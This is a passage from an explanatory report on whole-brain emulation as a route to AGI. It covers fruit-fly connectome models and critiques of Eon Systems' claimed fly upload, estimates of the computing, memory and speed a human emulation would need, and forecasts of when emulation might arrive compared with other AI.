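Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to modeling the fly's motion vision. They took the connections among 64 types of cell from the map, then set the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses by training the network to detect motion in videos. The trained network's predictions of how the real cells respond matched recordings from dozens of earlier experiments. The wiring and a correct guess about what the circuit was for together took the place of many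 measurements, though the wiring wasn't enough by itself here.

FlyWire's map leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, whose roughly 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into movements. Two newer maps include it. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes one of a female fly, known as BANC. A map of a male's whole central nervous system followed in September 2026, with 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor.

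Even these maps leave the strength of connections uncertain. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) counts 124 million synapses in the male map and 42 million in the female one. Much of this difference probably comes from how software detects synapses. For one type of neuron involved in memory, the female map lists only about a fifth as many output synapses as an earlier map of another fly. A model that uses synapse counts as connection strengths will contain such errors.

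### Pieces of mouse and human cortex

In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain in enough detail to identify synapses. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain. People have fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

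Samples like these are too small to test the wiring hypothesis on a mammal's behavior, because most connections in a cubic millimeter of cortex lead to or come from cells outside it. Modelers who simulate larger pieces use algorithms to guess the missing connections. Some have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with mostly invented wiring.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

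In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He said the company had needed only the wiring, the synapse counts, a list of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the integrate-and-fire equations.

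Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system worked. It repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu's brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few output neurons that the team chose by hand. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly, and another, oDN1, sets its forward speed. Others start grooming or feeding.
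4. The body carries out these commands for 15 milliseconds. Its movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

Most of the chosen outputs are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them. Eon's model had no nerve cord, so the team sent the commands to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Its controllers had already been trained to walk by imitating real flies, and Eon changed them only slightly. The company compared its approach to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. It also admitted that the visual activity in its model was somewhat "decorative", since it had little effect on what the fly did.

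The body therefore produced most of what viewers saw. Critics suggested replacing the brain model with a script that makes the body groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that even a random signal or another animal's brain could appear to produce fly behavior through such a body.

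Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained software to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The virtual fly walked like a real one. A worm has no legs, so the trained software must have supplied the walking. Researchers had also made a virtual fly walk and fly without a brain map by training an artificial network on the movements of real flies, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*.

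Andregg did not say what the 91 percent figure measured, so it doesn't resolve these criticisms. A reporter at The Verge who had studied animal behavior couldn't work it out. In a statement that Human Progress republished, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said Shiu's earlier model predicted motor behavior with 95 percent accuracy. That model had no body, so its score can't measure how well a virtual fly moves.

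The script objection shows that the video can't be used to tell a good brain model from a bad one, but not that Eon's brain model did nothing. Signals from the sugar neurons reached the feeding neuron through pathways that Shiu and colleagues had checked against real flies. Eon could have tested whether these pathways mattered to the virtual fly's behavior by shuffling the connections and running the simulation again, but its technical account describes no such test.

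Andregg replied to the critics that uploading has different levels and is not "a binary concept". Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Emulation comes in degrees, and Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, grade it that way. On their checklist, the brain inside Eon's fly is no more complete than Shiu's 2024 model, so if Eon's fly is a partial upload, that model was too. Eon has also not shown that its fly retains anything the mapped fly had learned.

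### Tests with the nerve cord included

Minnick and colleagues tested the wiring much more strictly. They built a network of 172,433 cells from the female map, including the nerve cord, and kept Shiu's equations and numbers without tuning. They chose 15 pathways whose role in living flies was already known and wrote down in advance what would count as success. They also ran a control network in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners.

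Seven pathways passed in the real network and failed in the control. For instance, sugar activated the feeding neuron, and adding a bitter taste suppressed it. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input synapses. Seven passes is impressive for a model with no fitting, but more than half of the pathways failed or passed only with help.

The researchers then gave the network a body and released it in arenas with 32 odor sources in total. The virtual fly reached 95 percent of them with the measured wiring and 18 percent with the control wiring. They concluded that navigation needs the measured wiring.

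However, the fly's turn depended partly on a rule that the researchers had written by hand. The rule compared the odor on the left with the odor on the right and turned the fly accordingly. The network contributed the valence, a number that measures the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. Minnick and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment didn't show the connectome computing the turn.

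Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and varied the rule and the valence separately. The table gives the average number of sources, out of 32, that the rebuilt fly reached.

| Setting | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Odor-learning center removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network sets the valence | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |
| Hand-written rule switched off | 1.9 | Not reported | Not reported |

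A fly that wandered at random also reached 1.9 sources. The rebuilt fly did worse than the original, so it was not an exact copy. But once the valence was positive, a shuffled network, or one without the odor-learning center, navigated as well as the real one. Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring is a good test only if the network itself has to produce the behavior.

Muñoz Arias ran both the male and the female map and labeled every engineered part. Some behaviors came from the wiring alone. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend, and pushing a leg joint made the leg's motor neurons resist. The leg reflex persisted in 39 of 40 trials with different artificial muscles and motors, which suggests that it depends much more on the wiring than on the muscles.

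The wiring did not produce coordinated movement. Neither virtual fly could hold its body up. On the ground, with all six legs down, the fly tipped over instead of walking, and in the air it tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. Muñoz Arias had to add a walking controller and a trained flight controller, which the connectome could then steer. He offers several possible reasons, including that synapse counts measure connection strength poorly, that the model lacks neuromodulation, and that the virtual body may differ from a real fly's.

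### What developers did with the male map

The male map is free to download, and within days developers had connected it to the video games Minecraft, Doom and Beat Saber and to a bitcoin trading program (Ferreira, 2026, *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*). Fly neurons have no natural link to actions such as buying bitcoin, so each developer had to decide which activity would count as which action, or train software to decide. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

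Other researchers have asked whether a fly's wiring is a useful design for AI. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the female brain's wiring into a network that learns to control a virtual fly's body. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) trains a network built from the male map on addition and language. Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) reports that the real wiring beat rewired controls on both tasks, but another study found no consistent advantage on a different task.

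Neither kind of project tests the wiring hypothesis. Training changes the connection strengths to suit the task, so a trained network may do things the fly never could, and its success reveals little about how the fly's brain works.

### Why a model with fixed synapses cannot learn

Shiu's model can't form lasting memories, because the strength W of each connection never changes. Only two quantities in each neuron change while the model runs, the voltage v and the incoming signal g. Without input, g fades within a few tens of milliseconds and v returns to −52. Suppose the virtual fly smells an odor, receives an electric shock, and then rests until its neurons fall silent. Every number in the model is then the same as before the shock, so if the fly smells the odor again, it will respond as though the shock had never happened.

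A network with fixed connections can hold information for as long as its neurons keep one another active. Language models similarly use what a user wrote earlier in a conversation without changing their connections. But a fly that learns to avoid an odor still avoids it after that activity has ended, which requires a longer-lasting change in its brain. Andregg acknowledged that without plasticity rules, Eon's fly "cannot form long-term memories".

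A connectome doesn't contain the plasticity rules, so modelers have to get them from other experiments. Minnick and colleagues did this for one kind of learning that biologists understand well. In the mushroom body, the fly's center for learning about odors, Kenyon cells respond to smells and connect to output neurons that promote approach or avoidance. When a Kenyon cell has just been active and dopamine signals something bad, the cell's connections to some of the approach neurons weaken.

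The researchers added this rule to 8,377 connections and trained the virtual fly with an odor and a simulated punishment. All 20 flies reached the odor's source before training, and none did afterward. Training had lowered the valence from 1.41 to −0.33, so the hand-written rule turned the flies away.

This looked like learning, but punishment without any odor had the same effect. About two-thirds of the model's Kenyon cells were active even without an odor, so punishment always weakened their connections. In a living fly, only 5 to 10 percent respond to a given odor. The researchers traced the problem to a group of neurons whose chemical synapses had too much influence in the model. In real flies, these neurons act largely through electrical junctions, which the map doesn't show. When the researchers cut the strength of those synapses to 15 percent, the simulated flies learned to avoid the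 odor only if it had come with the punishment.

The correct plasticity rule therefore worked only when the network was active in the right way. The team found the error because they knew what Kenyon cells do and how many should respond, the kind of knowledge Byrnes thinks emulators need. Hanson could answer that the missing fact was about how one type of cell sends its signals, which his plan already requires emulators to know.

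### What else the maps leave out

Another clear failure involved electrical junctions. When something looms over a fly, a neuron called the giant fiber makes it jump by signaling motor neurons through these junctions. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses from the giant fibers to those motor neurons, about 0.5 percent of the motor neurons' input, and these synapses had no effect in the model. The pathway worked after Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand.

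Nearly all of these models also lack neuromodulators. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis for water. Shiu's model responds to water and Minnick's does not, but neither can change its response, because neither represents thirst. They don't represent hunger, sleepiness or readiness to mate either. Such a model may imitate a fly in one state, but it can't switch between states.

Other failures have no obvious cause. Flies extend the proboscis when they taste sugar with their feet, but in Muñoz Arias's experiments neither the male nor the female network produced this response. He found that the pathway from the feet has more steps than the one from the mouth and is at least 20 times weaker when strength is calculated from synapse counts. Either some of those synapses are much stronger than their number suggests, or the signal depends on something missing from the map.

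Recordings from the same animal would help to decide such cases. The virtual male, but not the virtual female, backed away when something touched its antenna. This could reflect a difference between the sexes or between two individuals, or a mistake in one of the maps. Nobody can check which, because nobody recorded how those two flies responded to touch while they were alive. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine structure and activity from one individual "exceptionally rare". The cubic millimeter of mouse cortex is an exception, because researchers filmed the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons before slicing it, but it is only a piece of a brain and has no behavior of its own.

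### What would count as uploading a fly

The Carboncopies Foundation asks whether a digital fly has the same internal compass activity as a living fly, changes state as a living fly does, and carries one individual's memories. A convincing test of all this would have to begin before the scan, as the memory test in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap does. Suppose researchers took ten flies and tossed a coin for each to decide which of two odors to pair with a shock. They would record each fly's neurons and behavior, then map its entire nervous system. A second team that didn't know the coin results would build ten emulations with the same rules for every cell type and every synapse.

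Each emulated fly would then choose between the odors. If all ten avoided the one that had come with the shock, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 1,024. The emulated nerve cord would have to move the legs itself, without a ready-made walking controller or a hand-written rule for turning. Each fly should also be able to learn something new and still remember it the next day. The emulated neurons should fire as the real ones did in the recordings, including when an experimenter silences some of them.

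Current maps might fail this test even if the rest of the model were perfect. In Minnick's virtual flies, learning weakened connections without removing any synapses. If living flies learn in the same way, a map that only counts synapses contains no trace of the training, and the ten emulations would choose at random. The builders would then need to infer each synapse's strength from its size or its molecules. Without those measurements, they might still build a fly that walked, flew and learned normally. This emulation of a generic fly would not be an upload of any of the ten, but it is all that the route to AGI requires.

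## The computing power, speed and cost of running an emulation

A faithful human emulation would not be very useful as an AGI if a building full of computers took five days to produce an hour of its thought. The computing power required depends on whether the computer has to reproduce the brain's mechanism or only match its abilities. Reproducing the mechanism may take thousands of times as much computing power as matching the abilities.

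### Copying the mechanism and matching the ability

A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, in a few steps. It could also simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator and have the simulated calculator multiply them. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that the second method is vastly slower, because the laptop has to keep track of thousands of transistors and wires.

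He also gives an example from console emulators. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz (3 million steps a second). A 25-megahertz PC could play its games well enough, though some needed patches. A programmer who wanted a perfect copy needed a 3,000-megahertz PC. Another emulator simulates every transistor of still older machines, and in 2011 no PC could run it fast enough to play the 1972 game *Pong* at normal speed.

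Estimates for the brain differ for the same reason. They are usually in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. The philosopher Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts about how much would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. His main method multiplies the number of spikes that reach synapses each second by the operations it takes to model the effect of each one:

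(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He assumes that the computer has enough memory and the right software, which may be very hard to write.

Byrnes uses the same method but prefers the low end of both ranges, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thinks even this is too high, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that figure. His reason is that engineers who understood the brain's learning algorithms could write them directly for computer chips instead of simulating the neurons that carry them out. His estimate is for a system built by reverse engineering the brain, and he gives 75 percent odds that a single good gaming PC from 2023 could run one at human speed.

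Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost of an actual emulation. In the more detailed of their two scenarios, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse briefly grows stronger or weaker with use. The program updates all of them every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition works out the total from their data:

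Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 operations × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Neurons: 86 billion × 345 operations × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

| Estimate | FLOP/s | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | An AGI that uses the brain's algorithms, rewritten for computer chips |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | Doing the brain's tasks equally well, by whatever software works |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | Modeling every neuron and synapse in some detail, without lasting memory |

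The emulation needs about 14,000 times as much computing power as Carlsmith's estimate, even though it leaves out neuromodulators, glial cells and long-term changes in synapses. By the memo's estimate, adding those long-term changes would roughly double the computing power needed. More detailed models would need far more. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

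Most of the gap between Carlsmith's figure and the emulation comes from unnecessary calculation. If neurons fire about once a second on average, a typical synapse receives a spike in only one of every 10,000 steps, but the program recalculates its state at every step. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one go how far its state has decayed since the last update. At the memo's estimate of about 100 operations per spike, this cuts the computation for synapses 800-fold, to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The neurons still need constant updating because their voltages change continuously, so the total falls only to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The memo estimates a reduction of between 10-fold and 50-fold in practice, since sending spikes between chips also takes work.

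The neurons now account for about 95 percent of the computing. Zanichelli and colleagues put the simple integrate-and-fire neurons in Shiu's fly model at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond each, compared with 3,450 for five-compartment neurons. If simple neurons were good enough for a human, the whole emulation would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, only 20 times Carlsmith's estimate. Much of the extra computing needed to copy a brain is therefore due to not knowing which details can be left out.

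### How many chips hold one brain

The memo measures hardware in H100s, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies have used. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second on a brain model, or 130 trillion with less precise numbers. Its advertised speed is several times higher, but only for multiplying large tables of numbers, which language models do constantly and brain models rarely do. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which would be more than enough for their detailed emulation. Running a brain model, it would reach only about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, even with the less precise numbers, and fall just short.

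An event-driven program would solve that problem, but it would still have to keep the state of every synapse in memory. Each synapse takes about 16 bytes, which cover its strength, its address and its recent activity. The variables for long-term learning double this to 32 bytes:

170 trillion × 32 bytes ≈ 5.4 petabytes

The memo gives a range of 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and rents for about $2 an hour, so for 5 petabytes

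5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

62,500 chips × $2 = $125,000 an hour

| State of the synapses | H100 chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 petabytes | 62,500 | $125,000 |
| 3 petabytes | 37,500 | $75,000 |
| 2 petabytes | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 petabyte | 12,500 | $25,000 |

The memo's central estimate is lower, at 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour. But 20,000 chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, so the emulation wouldn't fit without compression. The memo assumes that engineers would store most numbers less precisely and delete many of the weakest synapses, reducing the total to about 2 petabytes. Even that would take 25,000 chips, which the memo rounds down to 20,000.

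Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing half or more of its synapses. The weakest synapses may contribute little to a person's current behavior, but some might later strengthen as the person learns. An emulation without them could pass every early test but learn slowly.

Chips with more memory reduce the number required. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so about 17,400 of them would hold 5 petabytes. Each B300 replaces 3.6 H100s, so the total rent would fall only if a B300 cost less than $7.20 an hour. Large supercomputers already have enough memory for one person's emulation. El Capitan, in the United States, has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest brain simulation so far, which ran on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. LineShine has 22,680 nodes (separate computers linked by a network) with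 576 gigabytes each. About 8,700 of them would hold 5 petabytes, although most of that memory is of a slower type.

These sums cover only running the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the cost of first fitting the model to recordings too variable to estimate.

### How fast it could run

An emulation running in real time must complete 10,000 steps per second, which leaves 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each step. At N times real time, each step has 100/N microseconds. In the simplest design, one slow chip delays the whole emulation, because every chip must finish its step and pass on its spikes before any chip can begin the next step. Otherwise, a neuron could begin a step before a spike from another chip had reached it.

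| Speed | Time for each step | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100 microseconds | 11 for updating neurons, 89 for everything else |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | 11 for updating neurons, 9 for everything else |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | Less than the neurons alone require |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | Less than it takes to send one message |

The 11-microsecond figure is for the memo's cluster of 20,000 chips. Each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 1.5 billion operations per step, and an H100 can do 130 trillion operations a second. Even if everything else happened instantly, this emulation could run at about nine times human speed at most. The memo calls five times human speed plausible and ten times unlikely.

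With ten times as many chips, updating the neurons would take about 1 microsecond, but the rent would be ten times higher and the messages would be no faster. Feng and colleagues report that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to travel between directly connected nodes on LineShine. At 100 times real time, each time step would end before the first message arrived.

This limit is less strict than it seems, because signals in a brain also take time to travel. In the model that Feng and colleagues ran, a spike sent to another part of the computer had an average of 76 steps before it needed to take effect. Their software sends messages during this delay while the chips keep calculating. Some spikes had to take effect after a single step, but engineers might be able to put the neurons involved on the same chip. Chips that needed to exchange messages only every ten steps would have ten times as long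 to do it.

Memory bandwidth may be a tighter limit than the memo allows. The memo estimates that an event-driven program reads and rewrites 64 bytes for each spike that reaches a synapse, which comes to about 11 petabytes a second in real time. 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes a second at best. But the synapses that a spike affects are scattered through memory, and the memo expects this kind of access to reach only 10 to 30 percent of the maximum, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second. That is barely enough for real time. Running five times faster would take 54 petabytes a second, or 27 if the engineers had deleted half the synapses. On the memo's figures, a cluster of this size would run an emulation at roughly human speed, and five times that speed is optimistic.

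Electronics is faster than neurons, but each chip in an emulation has to simulate many neurons, 4.3 million in the memo's cluster, and its speed goes into getting through them all. People overlook this when they infer from the speed of electronics that uploads would think thousands or millions of times faster. An emulation could keep the full advantage only if every neuron had its own circuits. Even then, at a million times real time, each step would last a tenth of a nanosecond, and light travels only 3 centimeters in that time. The machine could be larger than that because signals could take more than one step to arrive, as they do in the brain, but it could not be the size of a data center.

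A modest gain in speed would still take an upload past the human limit, but it would be expensive to run on this hardware. The memo compares the emulation, at $40,000 an hour, with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. For the same work, the emulation would cost 200 times as much at human speed and 40 times as much at five times human speed. The memo also estimates that a language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, whereas an emulated person would need several hours.

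Hardware would also limit the number of copies. The memo cites a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If all of them ran emulations, they could support 2,000 at 20,000 chips each, or 640 at 62,500 each. Hanson's economy of copied workers would need emulations that run on far fewer chips.

### The largest simulations so far

Several teams have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, or a large part of one.

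| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | 1/578 of real time |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 1/65 to 1/119 of real time |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | None reported |

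The Digital Twin Brain's speed varied with how often its neurons fired, and at its slowest it took almost five days to simulate one hour. The team adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model's predictions of how those people would rate the pictures had a correlation of 0.655 with the real ratings. Brain scans like these average over huge numbers of neurons, so a good match doesn't show that individual neurons behave correctly.

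Feng and colleagues roughly doubled the number of synapses. They used magnetic resonance scans to decide how many neurons to put in each small region and how likely regions were to connect, then drew the individual connections at random. The model uses simple integrate-and-fire neurons, and its synapses never change because, they say, too little is known to set learning rules for a whole brain. In one test, the model showed steady firing with healthy settings and irregular bursts with settings meant to represent epilepsy. It could be useful for studying disease, but it has no memories or skills because its individual connections are random.

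The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 percent of the 18,432 nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸. Spike messages average 357 bytes, but the network is efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes. The processors also spend much of their time fetching synapse data from memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has tripled about every two years, while the speed of memory has grown only 1.6-fold and that of connections between chips 1.4-fold over the same period. Future machines may therefore run emulations more slowly than their peak speeds suggest.

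Random wiring also allows a shortcut that an upload could not use. Feng and colleagues wrote a program that doesn't store synapses. Each time a neuron fires, the program runs a random-number generator from the same starting point and gets the same list of connections. Along with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original in a smaller test. But a real person's connections don't come from a random-number generator, and a synapse that changes with experience has to be stored.

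Simulating even a small brain takes a lot of computing power when the neurons are modeled in more detail. In 2025 another team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex, with 9 million neurons that had realistic shapes and electrical properties. The simulation used 145,728 nodes, nearly eight times as many as CerebroSim, for about a ten-thousandth of the neurons. The comparison is rough because Fugaku is an older machine with much weaker nodes.

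### Specialized chips

Ordinary computers spend much of their time and energy moving data between memory and processor. Engineers have built "neuromorphic" chips that imitate synapses by placing memory beside the circuits that use it and computing only when a spike arrives.

The largest neuromorphic system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but more than 1,300 would be needed to supply 170 trillion synapses. Neuromorphic chips also work best with simple neuron models. Detailed models, whose voltages change continuously, gain much less from hardware that computes only when spikes occur.

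*Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes a chip that stores data and calculates in the same block of memory. Its designers say it can model complex brain structures in real time. The GPU in the comparison is Nvidia's A100, which is older than the H100. A 478-fold speed-up would greatly reduce the cost of an emulation if it applied to a whole brain, but that figure is the best case on a particular task. Emulating a human brain would also require many such chips to hold petabytes between them and exchange spikes quickly, which a test of one chip can't demonstrate.

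### Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation

Engineers might also run the full emulation for a while, record what it does, and train a smaller artificial network to do the same. AI companies already use this method, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of large language models. An event-driven emulation needs hundreds of times more computing than Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks require, so it may be possible to use far less computing, but his estimate doesn't show that distillation would achieve this.

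The time needed to train the smaller network depends heavily on what data it can learn from. If engineers can divide the brain into regions and train a replacement for each on its incoming and outgoing spikes, every second of running the emulation yields an enormous amount of data. Training takes much longer if they can use only what the emulated person says and does, because that provides far less data. The memo's guess is that a distilled network could learn, with fairly little computation, to respond as the person would over the next few seconds.

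It is much less confident about how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months. To learn that, the network might need examples of the emulation living through those months. Running the emulation for a year at human speed would cost about $350 million at $40,000 an hour, and would provide only one example of how a life could go. If emulations are conscious, the engineers would also be putting a person through years of experience just to produce training data.

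A distilled network would be a simulation unless its training preserved the causes of the behavior inside the brain as well as the behavior itself. A simulation could invent answers, as the diary-trained language model does. That would be a serious defect in a copy of a particular person, but someone who only wanted a capable worker could test the network on the job and accept it if it did well, even if it did not remember the original person's childhood.

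## Whether emulation or other AI arrives first

Someone who only wants a capable worker won't need an emulated person if other AI can already do the job. The value of emulation as a route to AGI therefore depends partly on which arrives first.

### How the expected order changed

Early forecasters often used the brain as a benchmark without planning to copy one. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1970 that a machine as intelligent as a human would arrive in 1993, give or take ten years. He started from an estimate that the brain has about 10¹² neurons and assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking. Fifty years later, the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the computing a brain does with the amount AI developers could buy as prices fell and their budgets grew. Her median date for AI that would transform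 the world was 2052, and within two years she had moved it to 2040.

Hanson thought emulation could well arrive before other AI, while Kurzweil and Tyler expected engineers to build AI before anyone was uploaded. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says that Kurzweil reached his 2029 date for AI by extrapolating technology trends until people could emulate a brain, which blurs his position because he expected uploads only in the 2040s. The same review cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, whose median date for AI that does every task better than human workers was 2061. The best-known forecast for human emulation at the time was 2064, only three years later.

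### Sandberg's timeline model

The date of 2064 comes from a computer model. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that the first human emulation must wait for whichever of three things arrives last:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

He then generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing the unknown quantities at random.

- **Hardware.** Each future gets a required level of detail, usually within one level of a model that tracks voltages and ion channels. It also gets a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a curve for computing power per dollar, which rises steeply and eventually levels off. Hardware arrives when the budget can buy enough computing to run one emulation in real time.
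- **Scanning.** Serious research starts at a random date within 30 years of 2014. Success follows about ten years later, with a standard deviation of ten years.
- **Neuroscience.** Work on turning scans into running models starts at the same date, but its length varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg considered this the hardest part to estimate.

Computers never became good enough for emulation in a fifth of the futures that Sandberg's model simulated. Among the rest, emulation arrived before 2040 in only 2.4 percent, before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three-quarters. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computing prices, the share of failures rose to 51 percent, although the median date for the successes was earlier, at 2059. The model assumes that a scan can capture what matters. Sandberg described its inputs as "the author's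 own guesses".

The median date of 2064 for the arrival of emulation comes from Sandberg's 2014 paper and assumes that emulation arrives at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, wrongly attributes it to the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom. The expert workshop behind that roadmap did not produce the date.

Hardware was the last obstacle in 56 percent of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. That order now looks out of date, because the largest supercomputers already have enough memory for one fairly detailed emulation. Schons says the central difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's properties. Sandberg pointed out that if hardware is the last obstacle, emulated animals will give the world years of warning, but if neuroscience is, a breakthrough could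 come suddenly, after outsiders have long believed the field was making no progress.

### Recent forecasts

Schons thinks researchers could build a good emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If that works, he expects a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, but he says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50. He bases these dates on technological trends and conversations with dozens of experts. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, also gave three to eight years for small animals and "a few decades" for humans, but its article reports on the study that Schons led, so it isn't an independent estimate.

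Neuroscientists in general are more cautious. *What are memories made of?*, a 2025 survey, reports their median estimates of when a member of each of three species would first be emulated: 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The human estimate is rough because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125. They expected even the worm, which has 302 neurons, to be emulated about ten years later than Schons expects for a fly.

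| Forecast | What it dates | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | First human emulation, if one ever arrives | 2064 |
| Schons | First human emulation | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |
| *What are memories made of?* | First human emulation | 2125 |
| Survey of AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Prediction markets and models of computing trends, cited by Sarma and colleagues | AGI | 2030s |

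Schons's date and the date from the survey of AI researchers are the closest to a tie. But that survey's median was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey conducted a year before, and Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Almost all of Schons's stated uncertainty is toward later dates.

Two other surveys bear less directly on which will come first. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025. It defined a "digital mind" as a computer system with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. Asked to divide 100 percent among the possibilities for the first digital mind, participants gave median answers of 50 percent for a machine-learning system, 15 percent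 for a brain simulation, 10 percent for some other system and 20 percent for no digital mind ever. Yet they put the probability that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience at 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine-learning systems. They evidently expected machine learning to come first because it is advancing faster.

The participants also gave a median probability of 27.5 percent that a digital mind would arrive before AGI. One participant recalled that before large language models, people expected the opposite order. These questions concern consciousness, so a language model that could do every job but felt nothing would count as AGI but not as a digital mind. The sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds important.

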